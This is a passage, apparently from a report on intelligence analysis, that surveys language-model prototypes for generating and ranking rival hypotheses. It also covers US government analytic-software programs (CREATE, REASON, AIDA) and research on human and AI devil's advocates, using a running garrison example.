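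An agency could replace ACH's count of inconsistent evidence and keep the parts that preserve alternatives, which don't depend on it: the list of hypotheses, the check on critical evidence, the report on every hypothesis and the list of future signs. To rank the hypotheses, analysts could enter rough probabilities and priors, then vary them to see whether the order changes. If it does, they should report that in the assessment.

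Software could also make better use of the evidence that the fourth step removes. An analyst would discard a report of flooding upstream because it fits an exercise, a bluff and an attack equally well. The report becomes highly diagnostic if someone later suggests that the vehicles are going to help with flood relief. A person is unlikely to reread hundreds of discarded items for each new hypothesis, but a program can rescore them all if the agency kept the list.

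## Language models that generate and score rival hypotheses

In most tests of ACH, the researchers supplied the hypotheses and people rated the evidence. A language model can do both, and several prototypes from 2026 turn a collection of documents into competing explanations, with varying help from an analyst.

The value of such a system depends on whether its list includes the true explanation and how high that explanation is ranked. Suppose a program lists the true explanation in 80 percent of cases and, when it does, ranks it first 70 percent of the time. Its top answer is then right in 56 percent of cases. Perfect ranking would raise this to 80 percent. An analyst who reads the whole list will see the true explanation in 80 percent of cases even without better ranking, so an agency that wants to preserve rival hypotheses should care more about what the list includes than how it is ranked.

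### Six steps and their errors

| Step | What could go wrong at the garrison |
|---|---|
| Propose hypotheses | The model lists three kinds of exercise and no bluff |
| Extract evidence | It skips the clerk's complaint about hospital generators |
| Rate each item against each hypothesis | It marks the ammunition loading as inconsistent with a bluff, although a bluffing commander would want someone to see it |
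| Look for missing evidence | It counts the lack of reports from the rail yard against an attack, although no sensor covers the yard |
| Rank the hypotheses | It counts the railway worker's story three times |
| Write up the result | It mentions only the exercise |

A model that proposes hypotheses before extracting evidence will tend to extract evidence about those hypotheses. If it extracts evidence first, it has to predict what will be relevant. A complaint about generators, for example, looks irrelevant until somebody has suggested an attack. The simplest remedy is to search the original documents again whenever a hypothesis is added.

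### An early attempt with evidence trees

*LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice et al., 2024) tested language models on three fictional cases that analysts use for training. Each case had 41 to 111 reports, many of them irrelevant. A program read the reports in order and, for each one, looked for related earlier reports. If a model judged that they belonged together, it combined them into a hypothesis, which could later become part of a larger one. The resulting "dynamic evidence trees" let the program follow several lines of inquiry at once.

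The trees helped most on the largest case, but the models mainly summarized what the reports stated. In one case, terrorists had put a bomb on a container ship bound for Boston. The models described people connected to the ship but didn't guess that it might carry dangerous cargo. In a smaller test, a model linked two people because their names were similar, but missed the link when the prompt also described two other people. The result also depended on where the names appeared in the prompt.

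Those models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date. OpenAI's o1 did substantially better in preliminary tests that year, so the results are weak evidence about what current models would miss. But the program takes the largest tree as its main account, and a better model would not fix that. At the garrison, twenty routine reports about an exercise would make a larger tree than three about generators, blood supplies and ammunition. The smaller tree would still be in the program's memory, so an agency could display it as a rival account.

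### How well models propose hypotheses

In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test of 988 cases based on finished documents, including accident investigations, accounts of computer outages and scientific papers. A model turned each document into a factual record that left out the document's conclusions, and 15 models then proposed hypotheses from the record. Another model compared their answers in pairs, and the results were used to rate each model, as in chess.

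Each model answered once in a single pass and once in a mode that let it choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH, brainstorming and building a chronology. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points from the techniques and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58. Across all 15 models, the average change was almost exactly zero. But averaging the ratings by field reveals a pattern:

| Field | Hypotheses requested | Models that improved | Average change in rating |
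|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigations | Several | 12 of 15 | +38 |
| Financial analysis | Several | 11 of 15 | +24 |
| Computer outages | Several | 10 of 15 | +13 |
| Machine learning | One | 5 of 15 | −17 |
| Social science | One | 4 of 15 | −25 |
| Biomedical science | One | 2 of 15 | −34 |

The techniques seem to help when a model has to find several explanations, which is the task in intelligence fusion. But the fields differ in other ways, so the number of hypotheses may not be the cause. The gains were also modest compared with the gap of about 345 points between the best and worst entries. Without Kimi K2.5, the average gain in the top three fields falls from 25 points to 16. Because the models chose their own combinations of techniques, the test can't show whether ACH itself helped.

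Zhong and colleagues read the models' intermediate work and found cases of what they call candidate compression, in which a model identified several plausible explanations but left some out of its final answer. They don't report how often this happened, but it was most noticeable when models used the structured techniques. An agency could guard against it by saving the intermediate lists and having ordinary software flag any hypothesis missing from the final answer.

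The ratings measure how good a list looks to a judge, and a highly rated list can still lack the true explanation. The judge's instructions also favor a few well-grounded hypotheses over many loosely grounded ones, and require it to identify the weakest hypothesis in each list. A list could therefore lose because it included the possibility of a bluff with little evidence behind it, the kind of hypothesis Heuer advised analysts to keep. An agency that chose its model by these ratings might choose one that leaves out deception.

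The results also depend on the judge and the scoring method. Two judge models produced similar overall rankings but agreed on only about two-thirds of individual comparisons. When the judge instead scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 5, nearly every entry averaged above 4, and the reference answers derived from the original documents moved from eighth place to first.

### Rating evidence with an analyst in charge

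*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of the same name that gives the analyst more control. A model breaks documents into claims, evidence, assumptions and objections, each linked to its source passage. The analyst writes competing judgments, and the model marks whether each item supports or counts against each judgment. The marks form a matrix like the one in ACH, with the items that best separate the judgments at the top. Analysts can change a mark or set an item aside to see how much depends on it. They can also ask the model for new evidence or objections, which are added to the analysis only if the analyst accepts them.

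In one demonstration, an analyst used five public reports to compare the judgment that the United States can close its supply gap in rare-earth magnets within five years with the judgment that it can't. Much of the evidence, such as limited refining capacity and reliance on China, was compatible with both. The analyst therefore reported that the documents did not settle the question and listed developments that would, such as new factories reaching full production. This is more useful than a summary that picks a side. Covering every possibility was easy in this case because one of two opposite judgments has to be true. A list of hypotheses such as exercise, bluff and attack could omit the true one.

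Another demonstration shows why counting items can mislead. A researcher asked whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients, and the program found 16 items in favor and 4 against. Twelve of the 16 came from four mouse studies, and the drug had failed in a clinical trial. The case for the drug depended on the unstated assumption that results in mice carry over to people. GroundWork marked that assumption as inferred, so the researcher could examine it separately. At the garrison, a similar assumption might be that an army preparing to attack would call up its reserves.

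Vink and colleagues leave to future work the search for evidence that is missing from the documents. The extraction step could also lose evidence that is present, because it discards passages in which the model detects no argument. This may be reasonable for policy reports and scientific papers, but it could easily discard evidence such as an intercepted complaint about generators, which contains no argument.

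Nobody has yet measured whether GroundWork improves judgment. Four professionals, from consulting, product development, law and immunology, watched guided demonstrations and commented on them. The attorney pointed out that a Supreme Court ruling outweighs lower-court decisions, a difference that the label "supports" doesn't capture. Intelligence analysts face the same problem when one report from a well-placed informant should count for more than a dozen rumors.

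### A rule for leaving the question open

Even a good matrix doesn't show how far ahead a hypothesis must be before an agency adopts it. Pareschi (2026), in *Analytic Abduction*, proposes that a system commit to an explanation C only if

score(C) ≥ τ

score(C) − score(C′) ≥ δ for every plausible rival C′ that is incompatible with C

The threshold τ depends on the consequences of being wrong, and the required lead δ is larger when those consequences are worse. If no explanation passes both tests, the system reports that the question is open, lists the leading explanations and identifies the evidence that would distinguish them.

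In a worked example, the system scores three explanations for a cyberattack: a sophisticated criminal group (0.832), a government spying operation (0.812), and a government imitating criminals (0.799). All three pass the threshold of 0.75, but the criminal explanation leads by only 0.02, short of the required 0.10. The system therefore leaves the question open, rather than reporting the top-scoring explanation as the answer, and requests evidence on whether the intruders tried to make money.

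People can act while the question is still open. In another example, three explanations for an outbreak all involve workplaces, so officials can improve ventilation and sick leave before they know which is right.

The scoring method is much less convincing than the rule. It relies largely on similarity in wording between an explanation and the evidence, and similar wording can express opposite meanings. In the outbreak example, the idea that schools were spreading the illness matched best with the observation that schools were spreading little of it. None of the three explanations included schools, so the error did not affect the result. But the same method could count "no sign of a reserve call-up" as evidence for an attack.

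An agency could keep the rule but use probabilities instead. At a threshold of 75 percent, the required lead would be redundant, because no incompatible rival could have more than 25 percent. If the probabilities were 60 percent for an exercise, 25 for a bluff and 15 for an attack, the question would stay open.

Pareschi acknowledges that an adversary could exploit the rule by supplying enough conflicting evidence to keep a question open indefinitely. An agency would need a deadline by which someone decides how to act, even if the question is still open. The rule also can't account for an explanation that nobody proposed. A report that leaves the question open between an exercise and an attack may seem cautious but omit the true explanation, such as a bluff.

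### Five analysts built on one model

In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) tested a complete system for investigating software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks, using problems with known answers. The system extracts a timeline of events and a snapshot of the truck's systems from the recording of a drive. Up to five AI analysts then work from these in separate sessions, and they can also query the recording themselves.

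One analyst builds a fault tree, which works backward from the failure through the combinations of conditions that could have caused it. Another looks for less obvious explanations by repeatedly asking "why" and comparing where the problem occurred with where it didn't. A third traces the code, and a fourth checks recent changes to it. If the person who reported the failure suggested a cause, a fifth analyst examines that theory and the others never see it. Every hypothesis needs at least one entry for contrary evidence, even if the entry only says that the analyst found none.

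The system then merges hypotheses that describe the same mechanism. A separate model session rates them, and in the final ranking a hypothesis also scores higher if more analysts reached it.

In 10 of 12 past incidents, one of the system's top three hypotheses pointed to the faulty file. A single agent with the same model and tools identified the faulty file in 8. Two engineers who knew the actual repairs also judged whether the explanations were right. One accepted at least one of the top three in 9 cases and the other in only 4, so estimates of how often the list included the true explanation depend heavily on the judge. Because the engineers saw only the top three, it is unclear whether, in the remaining cases, the system failed to generate the right explanation or ranked it below the top three.

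The evidence on ranking is just as mixed. In the 9 cases that the more lenient engineer considered solved, a correct hypothesis ranked first 7 times, compared with 4.7 expected if the order were random. For the stricter engineer, a correct hypothesis ranked first in 2 of 4 cases, which is no better than chance.

### Does their agreement count as corroboration?

Agreement between the analysts protects somewhat against mistakes that come from one technique, such as a fault tree with a missing branch, but much less against mistakes in their shared timeline or in Claude Sonnet 5, the model they all run on. The extraction step looks for unusual events, so it can miss the absence of an expected message. If no analyst checks the recording for that message, several may agree on an explanation that ignores its absence.

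Agreement among analysts can count for much less when they share a model and evidence. Suppose each analyst proposes a given explanation 60 percent of the time if it is true and 20 percent of the time if it is false. If three independent analysts all propose it, their agreement would multiply its odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. But if their common model and evidence make them act as a single analyst 30 percent of the time, their agreement would multiply the odds by only about 5. A ranking formula that adds credit for each analyst would give the explanation the same score in both cases.

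Seegers and colleagues note that in 8 of the 9 cases with an accepted explanation, the highest-ranked accepted one came from more than one analyst. This is weaker support for the formula than it seems, because the formula favors hypotheses that come from several analysts. Many of these would reach the top three whether or not agreement was a sign of truth. The study doesn't report how many rejected hypotheses also came from several analysts, which would be the useful comparison.

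In one case, the formula ranked the correct hypothesis third. A truck sometimes drove onto a ramp edge that it should have treated as a drop. The person who reported the failure blamed the speed control, but a brief burst of speed had switched off the search for dangerous terrain. Only the fault-tree analyst found this cause. If an intelligence system showed only the top two hypotheses, the commander would not see the correct one.

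Sharing the timeline cut the median cost per incident to $8.69, from about $21 in an earlier version where each analyst searched the recording separately. That saving is reasonable for a stopped truck, but an agency could easily afford separate extraction for a question about war. It could also run the same technique three times on one model, then on models from three developers, and check how often the agreed answers are wrong in each case. The truck study varied neither the model nor the evidence, so it can't show how much of the agreement came from sharing either one.

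### Wording, order and confidence

The ramp incident is also the clearest evidence of how a report's wording affects these systems. The single agent read the whole report, including the theory about speed control, and all three of its hypotheses followed that theory. The problem may not be common, since six of the 12 reports suggested a cause and only this one clearly misled the agent. Hiding reporters' theories from every analyst would also have done harm, because in another incident the analyst assigned to the reporter's theory was the only one to find an explanation that both engineers rated as fully correct.

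Intelligence agencies could copy this arrangement. An officer who asks "Is this the usual spring exercise?" has already suggested an answer, so the system could give the question to one analyst and a neutral description of the vehicles to the rest. The weak point is the model that rewrites the request, because it may treat a theory as an observation. For example, it might write "The vehicles left for the exercise" when only their departure was observed.

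The effect of order is easier to test. The older models in Yousuf's study were sensitive to where names appeared, and Zhong and colleagues had their judge read every pair of answers in both orders because judges can favor one position. Ding's test, which shuffled the answer options, could also be used to shuffle the evidence.

None of the 2026 prototypes shows that its confidence is calibrated, meaning that explanations it calls 70 percent likely turn out true about 70 percent of the time. In the truck study, the correlation between the system's ranking scores and the engineers' ratings was only 0.02 across all 36 hypotheses. Seegers and colleagues caution that the scores are not comparable between incidents. A commander therefore could not conclude that an attack scored 80 at one garrison was more likely than an attack scored 60 at another.

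### Why three hypotheses are still one channel

If an agency asks a model for three explanations, it will probably get three, however strong or weak the evidence is. The model may list "attack" only because the instructions called for variety, so including it isn't a warning the way a separate analyst's dissent would be. If the same model wrote the case for an attack and then rejected it, the "exercise" explanation hasn't faced an independent challenge.

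Any error in the shared evidence, such as the mistranslated "drill", also affects all three explanations. An agency should therefore record which model wrote each hypothesis and which extracted evidence it used. Ten hypotheses from one model and one extraction give an analyst ten possibilities to investigate, but they don't add any channels. If the model also wrote the search requests that collected the evidence, even new documents may repeat its blind spots. A hypothesis from someone who has read the original reports but not yet seen the model's list would better test what the model has missed.

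## IARPA and DARPA programs on machine support for analysis

Some of the ideas in these prototypes are older than the language models that run them. Two US government agencies, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), have funded software for analysts for years. IARPA is part of ODNI and serves the intelligence agencies, and DARPA serves the military. Each typically publishes a problem, pays several universities or companies to try different solutions, and has a separate organization test the results on common tasks. IARPA looks for a variety of approaches, and its teams do not compete against each other, according to DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips to improve intel*.

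### CREATE and its four platforms

IARPA's Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation program (CREATE) began in January 2017. Its platforms mostly organized people's work and did little analysis themselves. GCN reported at the launch that one aim was to help analysts explain why they had rejected plausible alternatives.

The University of Melbourne's platform, SWARM, was a response to how agencies usually write reports. Van Gelder (2018), in *Crowdsourcing security intelligence*, writes that one analyst or a small team produces a draft and others suggest changes, so the whole group concentrates on one line of analysis. He contrasts this with honeybees, whose scouts inspect many nest sites at once. On SWARM, any member can post a draft and the others rate it. The group then develops the most promising draft into the final report, borrowing good ideas from the rest. At the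 garrison, an analyst who suspected a bluff could make the full case for it in a separate draft, instead of commenting on a colleague's draft about an exercise.

Van Gelder told GCN (2017) that consensus was not the main objective and that the approach "requires ongoing disagreement". But the process ends in a single report, and visible ratings could draw members toward the leading draft. An agency could attach the losing drafts to the final report and hide the ratings until everyone has posted.

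Syracuse University's TRACE platform (unrelated to the 2026 search tool of the same name) gives analysts a report template with their sources on one side and optional tools on the other. They can tag passages, list hypotheses, debate them and record assumptions. In *TRACE*, Xia, Østerlund and colleagues also propose showing users what the others have done, so they can follow each other's work as ants follow scent trails. Someone who hadn't considered a bluff as a hypothesis could then find it on a colleague's list. But a person who sees that list before making their own is no longer an independent check on it.

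The voting feature has a similar weakness. When a user imports someone else's tag, TRACE counts this as a vote and moves the tag up the list. If one analyst tags the vehicles' departure "routine" and nine others import the tag, it appears to have ten supporters, though perhaps only the first analyst thought about whether the departure was routine. Another planned feature would protect dissent better by showing the spread of users' credibility ratings for each source as well as the average, so one analyst's strong doubts about an informant would stay visible.

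George Mason University's Co-Arg does more to separate its users. *Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018) describes a process in which a team first brainstorms hypotheses and informal arguments. Each member then works alone, breaking every hypothesis into simpler claims, attaching evidence and writing a report. Members spend about 40 percent of their time together and 60 percent apart, so Boicu and colleagues call the resulting reports only partially independent. They also tell people to form an opinion before joining the discussion, because some participants in early tests complained that the first contributor's framing influenced everyone else.

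When a conclusion requires several things to be true, Co-Arg gives it the probability of the least likely one. When several alternative arguments support a conclusion, Co-Arg counts only the strongest. One training example concerns whether a fictional sect has chemical weapons, which would require expertise, materials and money. If each has a 65 percent chance and they are independent, the probability that the sect has all three is about 27 percent, but Co-Arg gives 65 percent, or "likely". Counting only the strongest argument helps with fusion because three copies of the railway worker's story count no more than one, but three workers who saw the loading independently would also count no more than one.

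The scale is a bigger problem for rival hypotheses because Co-Arg labels everything from 0 to 50 percent "lacking support". At the garrison, a bluff at 25 percent and an attack at 15 percent would get the same label as a hypothesis with almost no chance of being true. The software's warnings are more useful. It alerts users who have found only favorable evidence for a hypothesis, which may indicate confirmation bias. It also checks whether they have settled on the first adequate explanation or ignored gaps in the evidence. A user could silence the first warning with one weak objection, but the check adds almost no work.

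The fourth platform, Monash University's BARD, has groups build Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Unlike the usual form of ACH, these networks take prior probabilities into account. BARD uses the Delphi method to reach a consensus, with people answering separately and then revising their answers after seeing the others'. An agency using BARD should keep the independent first-round answers.

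### Tests of CREATE

Good Judgment Inc. and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran the common test. For each problem, volunteers chose one of the four platforms or one of two controls based on Google Docs, one for individuals and one for teams. So many volunteers dropped out that the testers stopped early without statistically useful data. Even with enough data, the results would have been hard to interpret, because people who chose Co-Arg, which took a couple of hours to learn, probably differed from those who chose a shared document, and SWARM aimed for teams of 24 while the control teams had 12.

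IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)* lists three planned phases totaling 54 months, but the program ended in February 2020, more than a year early. Much of the published evidence comes from the platforms' developers.

SWARM produced the most impressive result. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (2020) compares reports that groups of professional analysts wrote on the platform with reports the analysts produced using their organizations' normal methods. The platform reports were better reasoned by 1.37 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average platform report was better than about 91 percent of the ordinary ones. The effect reflects group work, software and contending drafts together, so the comparison can't show how much the contending drafts contributed.

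*Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2021) compared people who worked unaided, used a conventional technique with steps in a fixed order, or used TRACE, which lets them choose the order. TRACE users reasoned best. The participants were US residents with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited online, so working analysts might respond differently. The control was also compromised in 40 cases because a few participants had been able to write comments on the source documents. The finding still fits the weak results for ACH in other experiments, and it gives software designers a reason not to force analysts through every step.

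All these scores depend on people judging the quality of reasoning. In one test, 15 raters used criteria from Directive 203 to score 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual raters were unreliable even after training, but averaging several raters' scores made the results much more reliable. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* raises a more basic concern, that nobody had tested whether the directive's criteria promote excellent analysis. A report can set out its evidence, assumptions and alternatives clearly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

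### REASON, a grammar checker for arguments

Analysts had to change how they worked to use CREATE's platforms, and IARPA tried to avoid this in its next program, REASON. The program's solicitation, SAM Daily's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) for Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online (REASON)* (2023), notes that many structured techniques take a lot of extra time and are therefore not widely used. Steven Rieber, who managed both programs, had heard the same complaint from analysts when he organized their training.

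An analyst using REASON would write a draft as usual, then press a button to receive comments. These would identify relevant evidence the analyst had missed, including contrary evidence, and strengths and weaknesses in the argument. IARPA's *REASON* compares the software to a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning, and stresses that it would not write the report. IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) gives the Curveball case as an example of what the program should help prevent.

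Suppose an analyst has drafted an assessment that the vehicles are on exercise. The software might retrieve the clerk's complaint about field-hospital generators and add a comment that the eight previous springs are also consistent with a bluff. This would recover evidence lost at the selection step, provided the intercept was in the collection the software searched. It would not recover evidence lost earlier, in translation or extraction, because IARPA required the systems to handle English text and left image analysis out of scope.

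REASON also has everyone work on one draft, an arrangement that van Gelder criticized. A comment that mentions a possible bluff is easier to ignore than a colleague's full report arguing for that explanation. But most analysts don't have time to write several reports on each question, and they may use a tool that takes seconds. For an important question, an agency could do both by having two analysts draft different explanations and running the software on each draft.

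### How IARPA planned to score REASON

IARPA explained much of the scoring in its answers to 168 questions from prospective bidders.

| Task | What the software produces | What the testers score |
|---|---|---|
| Find evidence | Up to eight ranked passages that the draft doesn't cite | Relevance, with less credit for redundant items |
| Assess reasoning | Up to eight strengths and weaknesses | Whether they are real, and how well the software explains them |
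| Write comments | Suggestions for improving the draft | Whether they are correct, appropriate and clear |

Each round would have about 25 problems per task. At the end of each phase, people would use the software to write reports, and raters would score the reports on six of Directive 203's standards: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy. This end-of-phase test is the most relevant to preserving rival hypotheses, because raters would score the treatment of alternatives separately from the accuracy of the conclusion.

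The evidence score is a version of discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure for search engines that gives more credit to items near the top of a list. In its usual form, an item in position *i* earns 1/log₂(*i* + 1) of its first-place value, so the hospital intercept would earn only 32 percent of full credit if it came eighth. That seems sensible, since a busy analyst may not read to the end.

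The discount for redundancy is less suitable for intelligence. The testers would sort evidence into categories, such as troop movements and public statements by leaders, and give less credit for repetition within a category. A second, independent witness to the ammunition loading could earn less credit, although an analyst would want that corroboration. A planted report of troop movements and a planted speech would count as two kinds of evidence, even if the same adversary wrote both.

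The testers would compare each system's list with the best list they could assemble from their own search and all the systems' results. This is fairer than relying on the testers alone, but no system would lose points for evidence that everyone missed. One bidder asked whether software could also name evidence that was not in the collection but would strengthen or weaken the argument if found. IARPA replied that systems could cite only items in the collection, so software would get no credit in the evidence test for suggesting where else to look.

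IARPA's rules may also have reduced the variety it wanted to fund. Each system had to run entirely within the test environment, so teams could not send questions to an outside service such as ChatGPT, but they could include open models such as Meta's if they had the rights. Two teams with different theories of argument might easily have built on the same model, and their software would then probably overlook many of the same flaws.

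No evaluation of REASON appears to be public as of December 2026, and IARPA's program page does not name the teams it chose. The page links to presentations by organizations that attended an information day, but attending did not mean winning a contract. The program's schedule may partly explain the lack of a public evaluation. Proposals were due in May 2023 and the two phases were to last 24 and 18 months, so the work would have ended in November 2026 at the earliest.

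Agencies have begun using AI to write intelligence reports, a task IARPA excluded from REASON. In the DefenseScoop interview, Rieber gave several reasons to think that high-quality automated reports were still a long way off. The CIA used AI to generate an intelligence report in 2025, and in August 2026 the magazine Reason, which is unrelated to the program, published *The CIA is making AI-generated reports for local police*. An automatic critic is still useful when a model writes the draft, but it should come from a different model family because models tend to favor answers from similar models.

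### AIDA and the conflict between sources

DARPA's Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives program (AIDA) addressed fusion more directly. Its systems started with text, images and video that contradicted each other. They extracted people, events and relationships from each item, linked mentions of the same thing, and assembled the results into several hypotheses, each meant to be internally consistent.

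At the garrison, one item might describe forty real tanks and another might show that a dozen were inflatable. An ordinary database would tend to keep one version, or keep both without flagging the conflict. The kind of system DARPA wanted would put the forty real tanks in one interpretation, perhaps with the ammunition loading, and the decoys in another. DARPA also wanted hypotheses to influence extraction, so that software could reanalyze an ambiguous image or phrase assuming a particular hypothesis was true. Once somebody had suggested a bluff, the software might then detect decoys it had missed the first time.

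The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested extraction, linking and hypothesis generation as separate tasks, and its early tests used material about the conflict in Ukraine. Testing the tasks separately helps show where a system fails. But internal consistency does not protect against a competent deceiver, and the interpretations count as only one channel of evidence because they share the same extracted data.

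AIDA was also one of five DARPA programs that helped fund *SmartBook* (2023), a later project that uses language models to draft situation reports from news coverage. The software generates questions an analyst might ask about an event and answers them with claims linked to their sources. The links let an analyst check the claims, but the choice of questions limits which alternatives can appear. For example, a section titled "When will the exercise end?" assumes an answer to the most important question, which is whether the activity is an exercise at all.

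A more recent IARPA program, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), studies weaknesses of language models such as bias and invented facts. Its research could make a single channel more reliable without making it more independent of other channels.

### Good arguments, independent errors and actual use

The published studies of SWARM and TRACE measured the quality of reasoning. REASON planned to measure that too, along with the evidence found and the accuracy of the finished report. AIDA's tests covered extraction and hypothesis construction, but none of these programs' measures listed here assessed independence.

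IARPA could calculate the missing figure with little extra work because every REASON system receives the same problems. Testers could insert a serious flaw into each draft and count how often all the systems miss it. One round of about 25 problems would be too small to establish a low all-wrong rate, but testers could pool several rounds without extra drafts or raters.

There is little evidence that analysts have adopted any of these tools. IARPA's example of CREATE's value comes from public health. In 2020, about 100 researchers from eight Australian universities used SWARM for three weeks to compare ways of relaxing COVID-19 restrictions, and sent the government a report on the likely outcomes of each. The platform evidently worked for a large group under time pressure, and the report gave the government several options to consider. But few intelligence analysts get three weeks to work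 on one question.

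## AI devil's advocates

An analyst can ignore a software comment about a possible bluff, and nobody else may hear of it. A devil's advocate is a person or AI agent assigned to argue against the favored view, whether or not they believe the argument. At the garrison, the advocate would have to make the best case that the vehicles are not on exercise, even when everyone thinks they are. The name comes from the Catholic Church, which created an office in the late sixteenth century to argue against candidates for sainthood.

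### The proposal after the October 1973 war

US intelligence considered making the role permanent after a failure much like the one that could happen in the garrison example. In late September 1973 Egypt began a military exercise, while Syria built up its forces near the Golan Heights. On October 3 the CIA passed on a claim in a report that the Syrian preparations were defensive, and on October 4 the agencies still judged a major war unlikely in their joint watch report. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6.

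A month after becoming Director of Central Intelligence, William Colby told Henry Kissinger that the agencies needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus". One of his staff acted as devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974, and the staff tried the role twice more that year. General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for the intelligence community, thought a devil's advocate might help with estimates that had passed unanimously year after year. An AI advocate could write a dissent for the annex, clearly labeled as artificial. A good candidate would be an assessment whose conclusion had been "exercise" for eight springs.

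Most managers the staff interviewed opposed a permanent advocate. They thought analysts should challenge one another earlier, while drafting. Some expected the role to push its holder toward ever more extreme positions, because everyone would know it was an act. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a dissent that the agencies had no reason to believe. Richard Shryock, who led the agencies' reviews of their own failures, thought the role had a more modest use in reminding analysts of what they might have overlooked. He wanted someone who did not share their preconceptions and did not read all the current reporting.

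In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, proposed a compromise in which a senior officer would act as advocate only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious harm if wrong. There is no record that Colby acted on it. The staff's own study had noticed that managers most readily accepted the options least likely to change anything. A review panel created in 1977 took on part of the job. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the CIA set up a Red Cell to write deliberately unconventional memos, and DIA appointed a devil's advocate.

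Israel created a devil's advocate office in its military intelligence service after the 1973 war. Fifty years later, Hamas still caught Israel by surprise. An official devil's advocate therefore doesn't guarantee a warning, though one failure doesn't prove the office useless, since nobody can count the surprises it may have prevented.

### Assigned advocates and genuine dissenters

Laboratory research gives the role some support. Charles Schwenk pooled the early experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* summarizes past research as showing that groups do better with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice. It reports the same for dialectical inquiry, in which two sides argue from opposing assumptions. These comparisons show that some conflict is better than none, but not that an assigned advocate is as useful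 as a colleague who really disagrees.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared three versions of the devil's advocate with a person who really held the minority view. The real dissenter did more than any of the three to stimulate good thinking in the group.

An experiment by Nemeth, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), rules out the explanation that real dissenters argue better. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people shared her preference for a low sum. In some sessions a third person argued for a high sum, either because he believed in it or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers scripted identical arguments for both versions. People who heard the assigned advocate tended to become surer of their original view. A commander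 who has heard a staged case for an attack could similarly feel he has dealt with the possibility.

In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. She also says that a single challenger, even a wrong one, frees others to speak, because a majority gets its power from being unanimous. An AI advocate might therefore fail to convince anyone that the commander is bluffing but still make it easier for a junior analyst to mention the field-hospital generators.

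### How an AI advocate works

One reason to use AI as a devil's advocate is that the role is unpleasant for people. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) points out that constantly playing the antagonist strains relationships within a team, and that people often argue weakly for positions they don't hold. A language model can write the opposing argument on request, but its designers have to decide what it argues against, when it intervenes and what evidence it can use.

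Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, built four versions for groups that also received advice from a separate AI system. Two versions argued against that system's recommendation, and two against the majority of the group. In each pair, one posted three short criticisms at the start and then fell silent, while the other took part in the discussion. The interactive version went through up to three steps whenever somebody posted a message:

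1. It classified the message as analysis, a question or neither, and stayed silent unless it was analysis.
2. It checked whether the message agreed with the position it was supposed to attack, and stayed silent if not.
3. It wrote one or two sentences challenging the reasoning.

Other designs handle timing differently. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the advocate spoke after about every eight messages, and another program blocked points the advocate had already made. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 read the conversation and scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's advocate message. The system sent the highest-scoring one if it scored above 70. The devil's advocate message scored higher when people agreed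 quickly and nobody had objected.

These advocates mostly reworked material the group already had. Córdova and colleagues' advocate had no access to the facts the group was discussing. An advocate that reads only the garrison draft could object that eight quiet springs are also consistent with a bluff, but it would have to search the original intercepts to find the clerk's complaint about generators. If it runs on the same model that wrote the draft, it will probably miss some of the same things.

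### Arguing with the AI's advice

Chiang and colleagues tested their advocates on 350 people in 120 groups. Each group read short profiles of criminal defendants and predicted whether they would reoffend within two years, after seeing an AI system's prediction. The researchers had excluded Black defendants with few previous offenses from the system's training data. In the test cases, the system was right 37.5 percent of the time on these defendants and 62.5 percent on the others.

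Of the four advocates, only the interactive one that argued against the AI's prediction significantly improved accuracy compared with groups that had no advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which is at most about 7 percentage points. Its confidence interval almost reached zero, and with four advocates tested, one borderline result could easily be chance. The improvement came mainly on the familiar cases. None of the four significantly reduced how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong.

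Chiang and colleagues suggest that the advocate might have done better on unfamiliar cases if it had known how the AI system was trained. An agency could easily tell its advocate that the selection filter was trained on what analysts opened in past years, or that no sensor covers the rail yard, so that its objections address the system's known weaknesses.

The advocates that argued against the majority had no significant effect. It may be easier to attack a machine's prediction because nobody in the group has to defend it. The advocates ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and participants complained that they repeated themselves and asked for information the participants didn't have. A current model would argue better, but Nemeth's scripted experiment suggests that weak arguments are only part of the problem.

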